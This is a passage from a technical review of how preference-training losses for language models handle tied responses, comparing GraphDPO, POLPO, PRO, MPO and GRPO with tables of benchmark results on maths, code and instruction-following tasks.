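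The noise is large in a bigger group. With eight equally scored answers, of which four pass, the partial-order likelihood pushes each passing answer up by 0.63 and each failing one down by 0.63. With one random order, the complete-ranking loss pushes the passing answers up by 0.88, 0.73, 0.57 and 0.37. Its pushes on the failing answers are +0.12, −0.22, −0.72 and −1.72, so one failing answer is pushed up only because it happened to come fifth.

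The gradients from random tie-breaking average out to the gradient of the partial-order likelihood only when the scores are equal. Yamashita and colleagues show that the partial-order gradient is an average of complete-ranking gradients, weighted by how probable each allowed ranking is under the current scores, whereas random tie-breaking weights every allowed ranking equally. Suppose again that A and B are both preferred to C and D, and that A scores 4 while the others score 0.

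| Order of A and B | Weight in the partial-order likelihood | Push on A | Push on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 95% | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| B above A | 5% | −0.91 | 0.98 |
| Random, on average | | −0.43 | 0.82 |
| Partial-order likelihood | | 0.004 | 0.67 |

Random tie-breaking pushes A down strongly, although A is where the labels say it should be.

Reusing one random order throughout training is worse still, since the model can memorise it.

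Breaking ties by a fixed rule avoids the noise, but the model learns the rule. Suppose a developer has four passing and four failing answers and breaks ties by putting the longer answer first. Length then decides the order of 12 of the 28 pairs. Even if length is unrelated to correctness, the longer answer ranks higher in about 20 of the 28 pairs (71%). Sorting software can also introduce a rule by accident. Many sorting functions keep tied items in their original order, so if a dataset lists responses by the model that wrote them, the ranking will favour whichever model comes first.

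### Training without the invented order

Liu, Sun and colleagues compared GraphDPO with losses for pairs, lists and sets. They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on GSM8K (school maths), MATH (competition maths) and APPS (programming), with eight fresh responses per prompt. DPO used the best and worst of the eight. SWEPO is a weighted group loss. The figures are percentage accuracy, averaged over several runs, without GraphDPO's optional reference solutions.

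| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.9 | 32.8 | 44.2 |
| DPO | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| MPO | 90.0 | 84.5 | 67.7 |
| SWEPO | 91.3 | 85.0 | 67.4 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |

The comparison with PRO is the most relevant to tie-breaking. Liu, Sun and colleagues describe their PRO baseline as GraphDPO without the graph, so it ranks all eight responses even when a check only marks them right or wrong. GraphDPO scored 3.6, 5.1 and 4.1 points higher than PRO.

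A smaller test on GSM8K isolates the effect of ties better. With two responses per prompt, the PRO and GraphDPO losses should differ only on ties, where both responses are right or both are wrong, because PRO still ranks them and GraphDPO skips them. At the starting accuracy of 81%, at least 69% of pairs would be ties. GraphDPO scored 88.8 and PRO 86.7, which suggests that ranking tied responses arbitrarily hurts accuracy, though each method was run only once. The gap grew to 3.7 points with four responses and stayed there with eight.

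Ties don't explain GraphDPO's lead over the other methods. MPO leaves tied responses unordered too, and so does LiPO-λ in its original form.

Liu, Sun and colleagues also argue that deeper graphs help. On APPS, GraphDPO's gain over the untrained model was 16.8 points on prompts with two layers, 25.9 with three and 36.2 with four or more, though the last figure comes from only 13 prompts. The two-layer group seems to include prompts with one layer. It contains 329 of the 400 prompts, but only 47% of the 400 had two or more layers, which leaves about 117 with exactly two. On one-layer prompts, the untrained model's eight programs all had the same pass rate, and where they all passed, training had nothing to improve. The trend may therefore have more to do with which problems the model could still learn than with the depth of the graph.

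#### Changing the order but not the likelihood

Yamashita and colleagues changed the comparisons but kept the partial-order likelihood. They trained two Qwen3 models on MBPP, three times each, with three versions of the labels. The figures are the percentage of test problems for which the model's program passed every test.

| Order used in training | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct programs above all others | 39.9 | 66.4 |
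| Layers by number of tests passed | 42.0 | 67.4 |
| Partial order from the tests | 44.7 | 67.9 |

The last two rows are the best-controlled comparison because they share every setting, including a learning rate chosen for the partial order. Leaving conflicting results unranked added 2.7 points on the smaller model and 0.5 on the larger one. The larger model's standard deviation between runs was up to 2.1, so its 0.5-point gain could easily be chance.

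Even the larger gain is surprising, because the two rules seldom give different results on MBPP. When the tests produce ranked layers, counting passed tests gives the same layers. Other partial orders were rare on MBPP, especially with the 4B model.

An artificial task shows more clearly how counting passed tests can mislead. A small model fills in a three-branch program for a version of FizzBuzz, in which multiples of 3 should give "Fizz", multiples of 11 "Buzz" and multiples of both "FizzBuzz". The tests are the numbers 1 to 60, of which only 33 is divisible by both. A program that handles 3 and 11 but not 33 passes 59 tests. One that handles 33 and 3 but not 11 passes 56, because it fails on 11, 22, 44 and 55. The count ranks the first program higher, although the second has the branch that most programs lack, while the partial order ranks neither above the other.

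With the partial order, all five runs reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program, after about 100,000 samples on average. With the same likelihood but a ranking by number of tests passed, two of the five runs did not reach 90% within 512,000 samples. GRPO with a pass-rate reward reached 90% in only one run. After 153,600 samples, its programs passed 98% of the tests on average, but they had a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly.

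#### Changing the likelihood but not the order

Yamashita and colleagues also compared three losses on the same partial order. The figures for MBPP and APPS are the percentage of problems on which every test passed. The figures for IFM5 and MulDimIF are the percentage of responses that followed every instruction. The MathIF figure is the percentage of responses that followed every instruction and also gave the correct answer.

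| Dataset | Runs | All pairs | GraphDPO | POLPO | GRPO, pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, 0.6B | 3 | 39.7 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.5 |
| MBPP, 4B | 3 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 67.9 | 66.6 |
| APPS | 1 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 25.9 | 23.3 |
| IFM5 | 3 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 61.3 | 57.1 |
| MulDimIF | 3 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 90.1 | 89.1 |
| MathIF, with reasoning | 1 | 31.9 | 24.8 | 33.8 | 30.7 |

POLPO scored highest in every row, but its lead over the better of the other two preference losses was only 0.3 points on IFM5 and 0.4 on MulDimIF. Its lead over all pairs on MathIF was about eight of 420 examples. The evidence that the exact likelihood works better than a simple sum or average of pairs is therefore much stronger for code than for following instructions. Partial orders don't explain that difference, since they were more common on MulDimIF than on MBPP.

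After training on AceCode, POLPO tied with GRPO on the original HumanEval tests and solved three to seven more problems than GRPO on the other three benchmark versions. These results again come from one run of each method.

#### When more order helped

Ranking samples in more layers can help when the labels support the extra distinctions. *Mult-DPO* compares two layers with four on MovieLens, where users rated the films. The four-layer version put films rated 5 at the top, then two groups rated above 3 but below 5, then unrated films. Using four layers instead of two raised NDCG@5, which measures the ranking quality of the top five recommendations, from 6.5% to 7.3% on the 0.5B model. The 3B model also improved.

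Part of this gain may come from training on more rated films, since the two-layer score is the same as in the paper's main comparison, where the preferred films were rated 5 and the others were unrated. Even so, the result fits the four conditions well. Each user rated films on one scale, and a whole star is often a meaningful difference. The method also never ranks two films with the same rating, so the result is evidence for layers and not for a strict total order.

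### Why the experiments disagree

With pass-or-fail labels, GraphDPO's loss is the softmax loss that Leng and colleagues averaged over the preferred responses. That loss did slightly worse than MPO in their maths experiment, but beat MPO by 2.4 and 2.9 points in Liu, Sun and colleagues' maths experiments.

At the start of training, when all scores are equal, losses that leave ties unordered can differ only in the size of their total upward push, which determines how much each prompt counts. This is because any such loss must push all passing answers up equally and all failing answers down equally, and the pushes add up to zero. The table gives the total upward push for a group of eight answers.

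| Loss | 1 passes | 4 pass | 7 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, averaged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| GraphDPO | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Partial-order likelihood | 0.88 | 2.54 | 1.72 |

MPO gives little weight to problems that the model nearly always solves, while GraphDPO gives them four times as much. Such problems are common on GSM8K, where the model started at 81%.

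On MATH, $\beta$ was only 0.002. Even a response that became $e^{100}$ times more likely would score only 0.2, so the scores stayed close to equal. If MPO ran with the same $\beta$, most of its deficit there must come from how it weights prompts, from other settings or from chance. In Leng and colleagues' runs, the added likelihood term directly raised the likelihood of every preferred response, which would partly offset MPO's small updates.

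Different settings may also explain GraphDPO's mixed results in Yamashita and colleagues' tests. On APPS, Liu, Sun and colleagues used $\beta=0.5$, at which GraphDPO soon starts to concentrate on hard negatives. Yamashita and colleagues used $\beta=0.001$, at which it hardly does. The two teams also used different models, subsets of APPS and rules for building the graph. Liu, Sun and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the reference model and gradually reduced it during training.

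Yamashita and colleagues tuned more evenly than most, choosing learning rates for the main methods on held-out problems. But MBPP had only 75 held-out problems, so each one changed the score by 1.3 points. On the 0.6B model, POLPO got a learning rate 2.5 times GraphDPO's. Unequal rates can't explain every result, since POLPO still led by 2.1 points on the 4B model and 4.1 points on APPS, where both methods had the same rate.

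One of their controls, GRPO–Pareto, is harder to interpret. It puts the pushes that POLPO would give at equal scores into GRPO's update. It scored 40.5 and 66.2 on MBPP, well below POLPO on the smaller model, and Yamashita and colleagues conclude that POLPO's gain seems to need the likelihood as well as the partial order. But with $\beta=0.001$, POLPO's pushes would have stayed close to their starting values, so the two methods were pushing responses in nearly the same proportions. GRPO also averages over the tokens in each response, and POLPO's learning rate was 2.5 to 5 times higher. These are the main remaining differences, and either could account for the gap.

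The experiments therefore give better support for leaving ties alone than for any particular loss that does so.

### Matching the loss to the labels

The table gives the most order that each kind of label usually supports, and the losses that add nothing to it.

| Label | Order it supports | Suitable losses |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison of two responses | One pair | DPO |
| Choice of the best response | One response above the rest | One-versus-many softmax |
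| Human ranking with clear, repeatable gaps | Strict total order | Complete ranking, all pairs |
| Human ranking or marks with near-ties | Ranked layers | Partial-order likelihood, GraphDPO, all pairs across layers |
| Ratings of interchangeable items | Ranked layers | Mult-DPO, partial-order likelihood |
| Reward-model scores | Pairs with a gap larger than the error | All remaining pairs, partial-order likelihood |
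| AI-judge comparisons | Pairs with a stable verdict, possibly with cycles | All remaining pairs; partial-order likelihood once cycles are gone |
| One pass-or-fail check | Two layers | GraphDPO, all pass–fail pairs, partial-order likelihood |
| Several checks with no agreed trade-off | Partial order | Partial-order likelihood, all supported pairs, GraphDPO without added layers |
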